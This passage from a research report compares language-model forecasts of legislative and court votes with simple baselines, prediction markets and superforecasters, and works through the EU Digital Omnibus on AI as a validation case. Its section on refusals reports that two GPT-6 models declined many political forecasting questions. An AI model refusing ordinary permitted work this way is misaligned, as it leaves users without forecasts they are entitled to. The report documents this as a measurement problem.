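The European Parliament is harder to simulate because its members belong to a national party and to one of several European groups. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, predicted 27,770 votes by 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024. They chose proposals with their own press release and debate, so the set leans towards prominent ones.

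A language model takes on the persona of each member, defined by name, age, gender, birthplace, country, European group and national party. It also reads the speeches in which the groups' representatives explained their positions on the proposal, with the names of politicians, parties and groups removed. The model reasons in writing, then votes for or against the proposal, or abstains.

About 77 percent of the actual votes were in favour, 17 percent were against and 6 percent were abstentions. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had a weighted F1 score of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting a vote in favour. This score averages the F1 scores for the three kinds of vote, weighted by how common each is. The model's majority prediction for each group matched the group's actual position in 86 percent of cases.

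Affiliation accounts for much of this skill. With a smaller Llama model, the member's name alone gave a score of 0.681. Adding the national party raised it to 0.722, and adding everything else raised it only to 0.728. The arguments mattered less than one might expect. In a version without written reasoning, replacing the real speeches with generated ones that argued the opposite lowered the larger model's score only from 0.772 to 0.753.

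Without a persona, the larger Llama model voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. With personas, it still predicted too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions, and it did worst on groups at the far left and far right. A company following a contested proposal would need to know how those members will vote. Given the difficulty of predicting abstentions, the results of Li, Gong and Jiang look surprisingly good. Their F1 score of about 92 gives abstentions as much weight as votes for or against, and is slightly higher than their agents' accuracy.

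The first vote took place on 16 January 2024, after the Llama models' stated training cutoff, so their training data should not include the results. The cutoff for Qwen2.5, the other model family that Kreutner and colleagues tested, is not public. Llama's training data may still contain some relevant information, since negotiators often settle a text months before Parliament's final vote and news reports on the deal may name its supporters.

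Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, provide the comparison with party lines that the other two studies lack. Their test contains 1,548 votes from seven years of debates in the European Parliament, half for and half against. The model reads the debate topic and a speech by the member whose vote it must predict:

| Forecaster | Accuracy |
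|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.2% |
| The group's most common vote in the past | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o, from the member's speech | 84.2% |
| The group's actual majority on that vote | 88.3% |

GPT-4o did much better than a rule based on a group's past habits, but worse than simply assuming that members side with their group's majority on each vote. The second comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody knows a group's majority until the vote. A fair baseline would use the position the group announced beforehand, which is often public.

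When Yang and colleagues withheld the speech and gave GPT-4o only the topic and the member's gender, its accuracy fell to 50.4 percent because it predicted "for" almost every time. Its skill therefore came from reading a position the member had already expressed. It sometimes missed sarcasm or mistook criticism of how a law was working for opposition to the proposal. Translating the speeches with GPT-4o before asking for a prediction lowered accuracy to 78.1 percent, so a pipeline should use the original language where it can.

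Both European studies rely on speeches from the debate, which usually comes shortly before the vote. A company that needs a forecast six months ahead would not have them. The votes in Yang and colleagues' test go back several years, so they may be in the models' training data.

### The Supreme Court as a check on method

Forecasts of court rulings raise the same problem, because judges, like legislators, tend to vote in familiar groups. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 predict every case argued on the merits in the US Supreme Court's October Term 2025. All four models came out before the term began, so they could not have learned the rulings in training, which makes the test cleaner than PolicyCast or the House simulation.

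Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices' votes reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideologically divided rulings, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

A forecaster can look skilful without reading a case. Suppose that six of ten rulings split 6–3, with the six conservative justices in the majority, and that the other four are unanimous, two with conservative outcomes and two with liberal ones. A forecaster who predicts the same 6–3 split every time gets 72 of 90 votes right, or 80 percent, and names the winner in eight of the ten cases, but identifies none of the unanimous rulings.

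An informal test on the previous term also found that a model overpredicted divided rulings. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes giving a popular AI model the briefs from each case in the 2024–25 term. The model predicted unanimous rulings in 21 percent of cases, but 42 percent were unanimous. Forecasts of winners also need a baseline, because the Court rules for the petitioner, the side that asked it to take the case, at least 66 percent of the time, according to the newsletter Legalytics.

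### How much a model adds to a simple rule

The size of a language model's advantage depends mostly on how much the baseline already knows about the institution:

| Test | What the baseline uses | Baseline | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, bill text | Whether the bill is federal | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Le and colleagues, text and earlier events | Whether the bill is federal | 0.86 | 0.89 |
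| Kreutner and colleagues | The most common vote overall | 0.666 | 0.793 |
| Yang and colleagues | The group's usual vote | 65.3% | 84.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | The group's majority on that vote | 88.3% | 84.2% |

The rows use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The models did much better than baselines that ignore the political situation around a particular vote, but only slightly better, or worse, than baselines that capture the main institutional divide. Developers could therefore start with one of these simple institutional baselines and have the language model look for reasons to depart from its prediction.

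Those reasons matter most when members break with their party. Suppose a majority party holds 220 of 430 seats, and 15 of its members join the opposition to defeat a bill. A forecast that everyone votes with their party gets 415 votes right, or 97 percent, but wrongly predicts that the bill will pass. A model that identified most of those 15 members could be more useful, even if it were less accurate on individual votes.

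Existing models tend to mispredict members who break with their party. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* had trouble predicting the votes of such Republicans in the United States. In Israel it wrongly predicted that three members of the Meretz party would oppose a 2017 bill on public transport on the Sabbath, although it was right about their colleagues. Simulations can reproduce party-line behaviour without helping to predict these exceptions. *PoliticalSim* (2026) uses language model agents to test theories of politics. Party discipline and constituency interests strongly influenced its simulated legislators, as the theories predict, but it does not try to forecast real bills.

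Reading what individual members say may be a more promising way to predict who will break with their party. Speeches raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50 to 84 percent in Yang and colleagues' test, and a pipeline could look for similar statements in interviews, local newspapers and committee hearings. To show that this helps, researchers would need to report accuracy separately for members who broke with their party and compare it with a forecast that every member votes with their party.

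## Language model forecasts compared with markets and human forecasters

Nobody appears to have compared language model pipelines with markets or expert forecasters on a large set of questions about bills. Existing comparisons use questions on a mix of topics, and few report separate scores for policy questions.

### Policy questions in a large backtest

Bench to the Future 2, FutureSearch's backtest with a frozen collection of web pages, has the most policy questions. About 23 percent of its 1,417 questions concern regulatory and policy actions and another 13 percent concern US government and public policy, or roughly 510 in total. All date from October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year.

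Liptay and colleagues ran four models as agents that did their own research, with a short prompt and no advice on forecasting. They also built a stronger forecaster, using techniques such as averaging several runs and recalibrating the result. The last column compares each score with that of a constant forecast at the base rate:

| Forecaster | Questions | Brier score | Improvement over constant forecast |
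|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,417 | 0.131 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,417 | 0.143 | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,417 | 0.151 | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 1,300 | 0.165 | 18% |
| Average of four agent runs | 1,367 | 0.125 | 37% |
| FutureSearch's own forecaster | 1,367 | 0.119 | 40% |

Liptay and colleagues do not state the base rate, but their figures imply that either about 27 or about 73 percent of questions resolved yes. They split each Brier score into calibration and discrimination, and accounting for these leaves an uncertainty term of about 0.198, which is the same for both rates.

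The scores are not broken down by topic, so the agents' accuracy on policy questions is unknown, but they probably had some skill there. If Opus 4.6 had done no better than the constant forecast on the 36 percent of questions about policy, it would have had to cut the error on the rest by 53 percent to reach its overall reduction of 34 percent, assuming the two groups had similar base rates.

Opus 4.6 led because of its research. When all four models received the same prepared summaries and could not search, its score worsened to 0.153, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.141.

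Liptay and colleagues compared their forecaster's written explanations with those of the three best single agents to see what set it apart. They had a model rank ten habits of good human forecasters, taken from a checklist by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, by how prominent each was in an explanation. Considering how the forecast might be wrong ranked in the top three in 38 percent of their forecaster's explanations, compared with 4 to 10 percent of the agents'. Their forecaster also put more emphasis on institutional norms and procedures (63 percent against 51 to 58) and on the people in power (43 percent against 16 to 37). These differences may not explain its greater accuracy, because its explanations followed a set structure and the agents' did not.

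Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 forecasts on which Opus 4.6 had done worst, either outright or relative to the stronger forecaster. They found a serious reasoning error in 24. Some errors came from relying too strictly on a base rate after circumstances had changed, and others from misjudging what leaders wanted or whether they would do what they had said.

One of the 24 concerned whether Brazil's Chamber of Deputies would approve a bill for a national policy on the circular economy, meaning reuse and recycling, between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The bill had repeatedly been scheduled for a vote that year, but none was held. Opus 4.6 gave approval a 30 percent chance in one run and 35 percent in another, while FutureSearch's forecaster gave it 70 percent. The Chamber approved the bill on 29 October, 12 days before Brazil opened the COP30 climate summit. In its first run,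 Opus 4.6 made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure and none about the summit, although the environmental caucus had asked the Chamber's president to pass the bill in time for it. The second run found information about the summit but still gave more weight to the history of delay.

One approval cannot prove that 70 percent was the better forecast, and because the reviewers looked only at Opus 4.6's worst results, the case does not show how often such errors happen. It suggests that a pipeline should always search for reasons why the people who control the schedule would want the bill passed now. The Chamber had also attached the bill to a 2012 bill, so approval would appear in the official record under the older bill's number.

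### What search adds on political questions

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models with no search at all. Their benchmark, Resolved Market Forecasting, contains 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. Six models saw only the question and returned a probability. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after 30 June 2025, a constant forecast at the base rate scored about 0.216. The four Claude models improved on that by 11 to 15 percent:

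| Model | All later questions | Politics (64 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.165 (48 questions) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.219 |

The larger of two Qwen models scored 0.210, indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller scored 0.234, which was worse. Li and colleagues treat all of these questions as falling after the models' training, but they list training cutoffs of July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Some of the answers may have been in those three models' training data, so their real advantage over the base rate could be even smaller.

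The political scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the 64 questions resolved yes. If 30 percent did, forecasting 30 percent for every question would score 0.21, and most of the models beat that. If 20 percent did, forecasting 20 percent for every question would score 0.16, and no model beat that. The 95 percent interval for each Claude model is about ±0.01 on the full set and would be roughly five times as wide on 64 questions.

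In FABENCH, the backtest that Wang and colleagues set on 1 July 2026, the eight main models scored between 50.3 and 55.0 on the Brier Index without search and between 51.8 and 58.4 with it. GPT-6 Astra with search scored highest. Its 58.4 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.173, which is 31 percent lower than the score from always answering 50 percent and 27 percent lower than the score from always answering 62 percent, the share of questions that resolved yes.

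Search helped much less on politics than on technology or finance:

| Domain | Questions | Average gain from search (Brier Index points) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 27 | +6.3 |
| Culture | 16 | +5.4 |
| Weather | 13 | +4.3 |
| Finance | 77 | +4.3 |
| Health | 24 | +4.0 |
| Economy | 65 | +2.7 |
| Politics | 33 | +2.1 |
| Sports | 17 | +0.6 |
| Geopolitics | 15 | −0.7 |

Most of these groups are too small to rank reliably. Wang and colleagues suggest that coverage of geopolitics consists largely of commentary and competing predictions, which gives a model little useful information. Much reporting on contested bills is similar.

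*TimeSeek* found that search lowered the scores of seven of its ten models on 30 political markets. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market price without search, but with search its squared error was 48 percent higher than the market's. Any later information that got past the search tool's date limit should have helped the models. The result may be worse than FABENCH's because FABENCH used newer models, or simply by chance, since each result rests on about 30 questions.

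Wang and colleagues examined individual cases in which search misled the models. One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by 15 September. With only the news archive, every model put the chance at 40 percent or less. With only web search, four models rose to between 50 and 75 percent. Two of those cited a launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than a newer statement from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. The launch did not take place. The models seem to have given more weight to how specific the unofficial report was than to its source and date. A pipeline following a bill could make the same mistake by trusting a lobbyist's post that names a day for a vote over a newer chamber calendar that doesn't list the vote.

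The models also relied on sound evidence about the wrong item. When asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness, they found the long production timetable for a gold coin but missed a one-dollar coin on a faster schedule. They could make the same mistake with companion bills in the House and Senate, or with two bills that have similar titles.

Search worked best when an institution had already signalled its decision. Without search, the models gave a 60 to 83 percent chance that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged in July. With search, they found the committee's split vote and the governor's guidance, and every model lowered its estimate to 30 percent or less. The bank raised the rate. A committee chair's published markup notice could be a similar signal for a bill.

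### Refusals on political questions

Some models decline to forecast politics. In FABENCH, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol each left out 22 or 23 of the 287 forecasts when they could search only the archive or only the web. Most of the missing forecasts were political. If 20 of them were political, each model skipped about 60 percent of the 33 political questions. Both models answered every question when they had both sources or neither, so the refusals depended on the available sources as well as the subject.

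Wang and colleagues scored each run only on the questions it answered. The refusals therefore do not affect the main results, but in the other two settings the GPT-6 models were scored on few political questions. Other benchmarks fill in missing forecasts. ForecastBench records them as 50 percent, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of that benchmark's published data.

That rule would badly distort a test on bills. If 2.5 percent of bills become law, refusing to answer on five bills in 100 would raise the constant forecast's score from 0.024 to 0.036, because each refusal is scored 0.25. It is better to report the number of refusals and replace each missing forecast with the base rate, which a user without a forecast would fall back on.

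### Beating the market price

On 54 questions, FABENCH compares model forecasts with the Polymarket price about a minute before the forecast date. Of these questions, 33 came from Polymarket and 21 resembled an existing contract. The models could not see the price because the environment blocked prediction-market sites. Without search, every model did worse than the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 Brier Index points. With search, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 above it.

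That result is little evidence of how well models forecast policy. Only two of the 33 questions taken from Polymarket were political. For 19 of the 21 matched contracts, the market used a different source to settle the outcome or a different rule on postponement, so its price applied to a slightly different question. Wang and colleagues note that Alur and colleagues, who assembled 1,610 questions from a popular prediction market, found that their forecaster did worse than liquid markets.

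*TimeSeek* shows that the answer depends on when the comparison is made. It covers 150 markets on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and scores each model at five points in a market's life. The table gives the Brier skill score against the market's price at that moment, so a positive number means that the model beat the market:

| Model with search | Just after opening | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
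|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |

Four of the ten models beat the market price at the start, and none did at the end. Early prices may reflect few trades and so leave out public information that a model can use. The large negative skill scores at the end exaggerate the models' errors, because they are relative to the market's own error, which is tiny once the market is nearly certain. If the market's Brier score is 0.02, a skill score of −0.83 means the model scored 0.037.

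Models also did better when traders were unsure. Seven of the ten beat the market when its price was between 40 and 60 percent, but all ten did much worse than the market when the price was below 10 or above 90 percent. When Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the price by more than 20 points, it beat the market 81 percent of the time in the 40 to 60 percent range (68 cases) and 20 percent of the time at the extremes (81 cases). The same market can appear up to five times in these counts, and *TimeSeek* gives no confidence intervals.

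On politics, all ten models did worse than the market. Their squared error was between 38 and 102 percent higher.

### The market price as a baseline for bills

Most bills have no prediction market. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes these markets as covering only a small sample of general-interest questions. The bills they cover tend to be ones that have already advanced. A pipeline that does as well as the market on famous bills may do much worse on the rest, which get less press coverage.

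Even when a question has a market, few people may be trading in it. Half of the Polymarket questions in FABENCH had a lifetime trading volume of $10,400 or less, and one had only $732. In a market that small, a single trader can set the price, and the price can stay unchanged for days after a committee acts, so beating the market is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

Prices for unlikely bills can also stay too high because traders earn little by correcting them. Suppose a bill has a 1.7 percent chance of becoming law before the current Congress ends in two years, and its price is 5 percent. A trader who bets against it pays 95 cents for an expected payout of 98.3 cents, a gain of 3.5 percent over two years before fees. Many traders would rather keep the money in a savings account. A base rate that accounts for a bill's stage and the time left may be a harder baseline to beat than the market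 price.

Insider knowledge can make market prices harder to beat. Legislators, their staff and lobbyists often know of a deal before the public does, and some of them may trade or talk to people who do. *TimeSeek* suggests a related reason for the models' poor results on politics, which is that political markets may contain information that public web searches rarely recover. Suppose a governor's aides know on Monday that she will sign a bill on Friday, and trading on that knowledge lifts the price from 30 to 80 percent. A pipeline that reads every public document and forecasts 35 percent will lose to the market even if it judged the public evidence perfectly. The price is still a fair benchmark for a company that can look it up, but comparing a pipeline with it is a poor way to measure how well the pipeline reasons.

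The market price must also come from the same time as the forecast. On 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.084 for the market price on the day the question set was built and 0.077 for the price ten days later, when forecasts were due. A pipeline run today would have an unfair advantage if it were compared with last week's price.

### Superforecasters and the public

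The main benchmark for comparing AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which combines questions about data series with questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. According to Dominus, its Brier Index on those questions was 76.6 on 11 August, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

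The human forecasts in this comparison are old and few. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. No recent system answered the same questions, so the Institute adjusts for difficulty, and it warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which runs Good Judgment Open and sells superforecasters' services, criticizes the comparison more sharply on the same grounds.

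ForecastBench also shows entrants a market price for each market question, so a system can score well by repeating it. Dominus calculated that submitting the price unchanged would give an index of 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have no research tools, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown. The test is somewhat too harsh, because it uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer. No entry, human or machine, significantly beat that newer price after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

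Metaculus runs a cleaner contest, in which its bots and a group of professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same new questions and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome, so zero is a tie. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score about −20 if they gave the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and the Pros gave it 61 percent.

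| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Pros significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The newest result is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The bot team combined the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 bots did far worse, scoring −12.1. Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot.

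Metaculus reports that the Pros did better on 64 percent of the 99 questions both teams answered in the spring, but the bots' wins were often larger. The bots were behind on the 63 yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and ahead on the 21 numerical ones (+3.5). Most questions about legislation are yes-or-no, though these samples are too small to support strong conclusions about the difference. The tournament included questions on politics and law, but Metaculus does not report scores by subject.

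AI systems passed the general public earlier. On ForecastBench, the median public forecast fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026. That count comes from *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies.

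### Why parity on mixed questions does not establish parity on laws

An average over questions on many subjects can hide a large weakness on one of them. FABENCH, for example, has 33 political questions out of 287. If a pipeline's Brier score on a set like this were 0.05 worse than the experts' on politics and 0.0065 better on everything else, the two overall scores would be equal. A company using the pipeline to follow bills would still get worse forecasts, on average, than the experts'.

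In *TimeSeek*, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the market on sports and economic data but clearly lost to it on politics, which gives some reason to expect a weakness of this kind. The models tested are about a year old, and the best current agents are stronger. Alexander thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but says researchers don't yet know how far that success carries over to other kinds of question.

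The questions in these tests also resolve quickly. The median FABENCH question had a deadline 62 days away, and Bench to the Future 2 ran for less than three months. A bill introduced in January has almost two years to become law, and an election, a scandal or a new committee chair can alter its chances in that time. Good forecasts over two months may come mostly from assessing the current situation accurately, which helps less over two years.

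The evidence on rare outcomes is also limited. The share of questions that resolved yes appears to range from 22 to 62 percent across FABENCH, Bench to the Future 2 and *TimeSeek*, whereas 1.7 percent of bills in the 118th Congress became law. A pipeline could match experts on the benchmark questions and still be unable to tell a bill with a 1 percent chance of becoming law from one with a 5 percent chance. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent, but entrants can see those prices, and most bills have no market price.

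Two forecasters may also differ in accuracy even when a study finds them statistically indistinguishable. In the Metaculus spring tournament, the 95 percent interval for the bots' score ran from −4.9 to +2.4, and an interval for the handful of questions about legislation would be much wider. Superforecasters may not be the right standard for bills. None of these comparisons includes their accuracy on legislation, and a lobbyist who has followed one committee for ten years might be more accurate than both them and the pipeline.

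## How to validate a policy forecasting system

To measure how well a pipeline forecasts legislation, a researcher has to write questions about many measures and settle the forecast dates, baselines and scoring rules before the outcomes occur. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that postponed parts of the AI Act, is a useful case for working through these choices because its official record is public and a European Commission spokesperson ruled out a delay about a year before the law took effect.

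### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers, schools and border authorities use. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for standalone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. In mid-2025 some companies and several EU governments pressed for a pause. On 4 July 2025 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Act would keep to its legal timeline with "no grace period", according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). Two weeks later the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) wrote that the timeline was unchanged. In September the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen,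 still opposed a delay, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported that the Commission was considering a "stop the clock" proposal for November or December.

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought the two could reach a deal as early as 28 April and expected formal adoption by July, but the talks that day broke down after 12 hours. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warned in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026) that the August deadline might apply after all. All three institutions already accepted the delay and its new dates, but they disagreed about how the AI Act should fit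 with existing EU product safety laws.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council adopted it on 29 June, and the European Parliament and Council signed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July, according to the EU's legal register. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July and it took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). That was six days before the duties for standalone systems would have started. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products on 2 August 2028. The law firm Steptoe (2026) stresses that the regulation did not suspend duties already in force, such as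 those on general-purpose AI models, and kept the start date for most transparency duties at 2 August 2026.

### Turning the case into questions

This one law supports several separate questions:

| Question | Resolves yes if | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the EU adopt the omnibus by 2 August 2026? | the Official Journal publishes a regulation from procedure 2025/0359(COD) by that date | Yes |
| Will the EU delay the high-risk duties for standalone systems? | on 2 August 2026, the law in force sets a later start date for them | Yes |
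| Will the new date for those systems be 2 December 2027? | the published regulation gives exactly that date | Yes |
| Will negotiators reach a deal by 30 April 2026? | Parliament and the Council both announce a provisional agreement by then | No |
| Will medical devices get the same exemption as machinery? | the published regulation moves both out of the Act's main product list | No |

The first question names a publication because "adopt" could mean the Council's vote on 29 June, the signature on 8 July or the publication on 24 July. All three came before 2 August, so the choice made no difference. With a deadline of 30 June, the question would have resolved yes if "adopt" meant the vote and no if it meant the signature or the publication.

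The procedure number, from the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also prevents confusion between the two regulations proposed in the Commission's package. One covers AI and the other covers digital law more generally, but writers use "digital omnibus" for either. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negotiators gave priority to the AI proposal because of the August deadline, so the two could easily have had different outcomes on that date.

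Official sources can also disagree on dates. The Council's background list dates the Commission's proposal to 17 November and the deal to 6 May. Other sources date the proposal to 19 November, and some, including the Commission, date the deal to 7 May. The negotiators finished in the early hours, which may explain the different dates for the deal. A question with a deadline of 6 May would need to name one source and a time zone.

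The question about the new date depends on the first question. If the EU had adopted nothing, the date question would have resolved no, even if the forecaster knew which date the negotiators preferred. With an 80 percent chance of adoption and a 95 percent chance of that date if adoption happened, the right forecast for the date question was 76 percent. A researcher who wants to test only knowledge of the content can void the question if adoption fails, but this leaves fewer resolved questions.

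These five questions would be unfair in a real test, because anyone writing them after July 2026 knows the answers. A fairer method is to apply one template to every measure that meets a rule fixed in advance. For example, a test could cover all ten omnibus packages that the Commission has put forward since February 2025, including any that stalled. Templates can still miss provisions added after the proposal. The omnibus also banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a ban that members of Parliament proposed after a scandal over the chatbot Grok. Questions written only from the Commission's proposal would probably have missed it.

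### How wording decides the answer

The answer to a forecasting question can depend on how a single phrase is interpreted. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether Congress would enact a law that "substantively regulates" AI. If Congress had enacted a copy of the omnibus, the postponement would not have counted, because it creates no binding requirement. The ban on tools for making sexual images probably would have counted, because RAND's criteria include bans on uses, if they specifically target AI. Yet RAND excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with the same harm, as a law about publication.

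RAND's title and criteria also differ slightly. The title includes laws that "authorize" regulation of AI, while the criteria require a bill that regulates AI development or restricts its use. A law that only let an agency write AI rules later would fit the title but might not meet the criteria. RAND's staff would have had to decide whether such a law counted, and a pipeline cannot forecast that decision from political news.

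Forecasting questions with similar titles can have quite different resolution criteria. In May 2026 traders on the play-money site Manifold put the chance of an AI safety law or executive order that year at 26 percent, in Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. On 3 June Polymarket's price for an "AI safety bill" by the same deadline was 9 percent, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. An executive order can resolve Manifold's question, but only if it imposes safety requirements based on a model's general capabilities. Polymarket's question requires a signed bill, though a bill that only stopped AI systems from being used in certain applications would be enough. One Manifold trader raised his estimate after reports that the White House was studying an order on vetting new models, but such an order could not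 have resolved Polymarket's question.

The attempt to block state AI laws in the United States is an even clearer example. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on such laws from that year's budget bill, according to Inside Privacy. Three forecasting sites asked about the subject in different ways:

| Site | What counts as yes | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
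| Good Judgment Open | the Senate approves a moratorium of any length in a budget reconciliation bill before 2026 | 3% | No |
| Metaculus | the budget bill becomes law before July 2026 with a moratorium of at least five years | 0.1% | No |
| Manifold | any federal law that overrides or penalises some state AI rules by 3 January 2027 | 38% | Open in late November 2026 |

Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) also counted a moratorium that applied only to states receiving federal money. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened the day before the Senate removed the provision. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* had the broadest definition and the latest deadline, which partly explains its much higher forecast. Pooling the three as "the moratorium question"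 would average forecasts of different events.

Then, on 11 December 2025, the president signed an executive order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It created a task force to challenge those laws in court and restricted some federal funding for states that have them. All three questions require legislation, so the order doesn't count for any of them. But AGORA, a database of AI policies, labels the order "Enacted" in its entry *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A pipeline that relied on that label could wrongly count the order as a law.

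The order also partly fulfilled the State of AI Report's prediction that Trump would issue an order banning state AI legislation and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* calls the prediction partially resolved, while noting that the order calls for suing states and does not ban their laws. Proper scoring rules can't score a partially resolved prediction, so it would have been better to ask two questions, one on whether the president would sign an order directed against state AI laws and one on whether the Supreme Court would strike it down.

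### Forecast dates and scoring over time

A researcher should ask the same question on several forecast dates, because the evidence changes. The table follows an invented pipeline that forecasts whether the EU will have postponed the duties for standalone systems by 2 August 2026:

| Forecast date | Latest public development | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | the Commission has ruled out a pause | 5% | 0.9025 |
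| 24 September 2025 | the Commission is considering a proposal | 15% | 0.7225 |
| 20 November 2025 | the Commission has proposed the omnibus | 45% | 0.3025 |
| 15 April 2026 | Parliament and the Council are negotiating | 85% | 0.0225 |
| 30 April 2026 | the talks have broken down | 65% | 0.1225 |
| 8 May 2026 | negotiators have a deal | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 17 June 2026 | Parliament has approved the deal | 98% | 0.0004 |

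The average over the seven dates is 0.30. Weighting each forecast by the number of days until the next one, or until the law took effect, raises the average to 0.40, because the early forecasts stood longest. Reporting only the 8 May forecast would give a score of 0.0025. All three figures describe the same pipeline, so the researcher has to choose the weighting before the test starts. Reporting scores separately by time left before the deadline is more informative than any single average.

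The early forecasts may not have been mistakes, since 5 percent on 18 July 2025 seems reasonable after such a firm denial from the institution that would have to make the proposal. But a pipeline that never went above 5 percent for any denied policy would miss every reversal, so a test needs many cases of denied policies. Threats can also mislead a forecaster. In one of Liptay and colleagues' cases, a Nigerian university union had threatened an indefinite strike at a press conference, and Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance of a strike lasting at least a week at 72 to 75 percent. The union suspended its action and later signed an agreement. Liptay and colleagues point out that the union's president had said at the same press conference that the union would meet later to decide when to begin.

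Metaculus limits the weighting problem by scoring the forecast that stands at a chosen "spot scoring" time. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) opened in October 2023 and had its spot scoring time three days later. The question's page now shows a community forecast of 99 percent and a resolution of yes, but the forecast may have been different on the scoring date.

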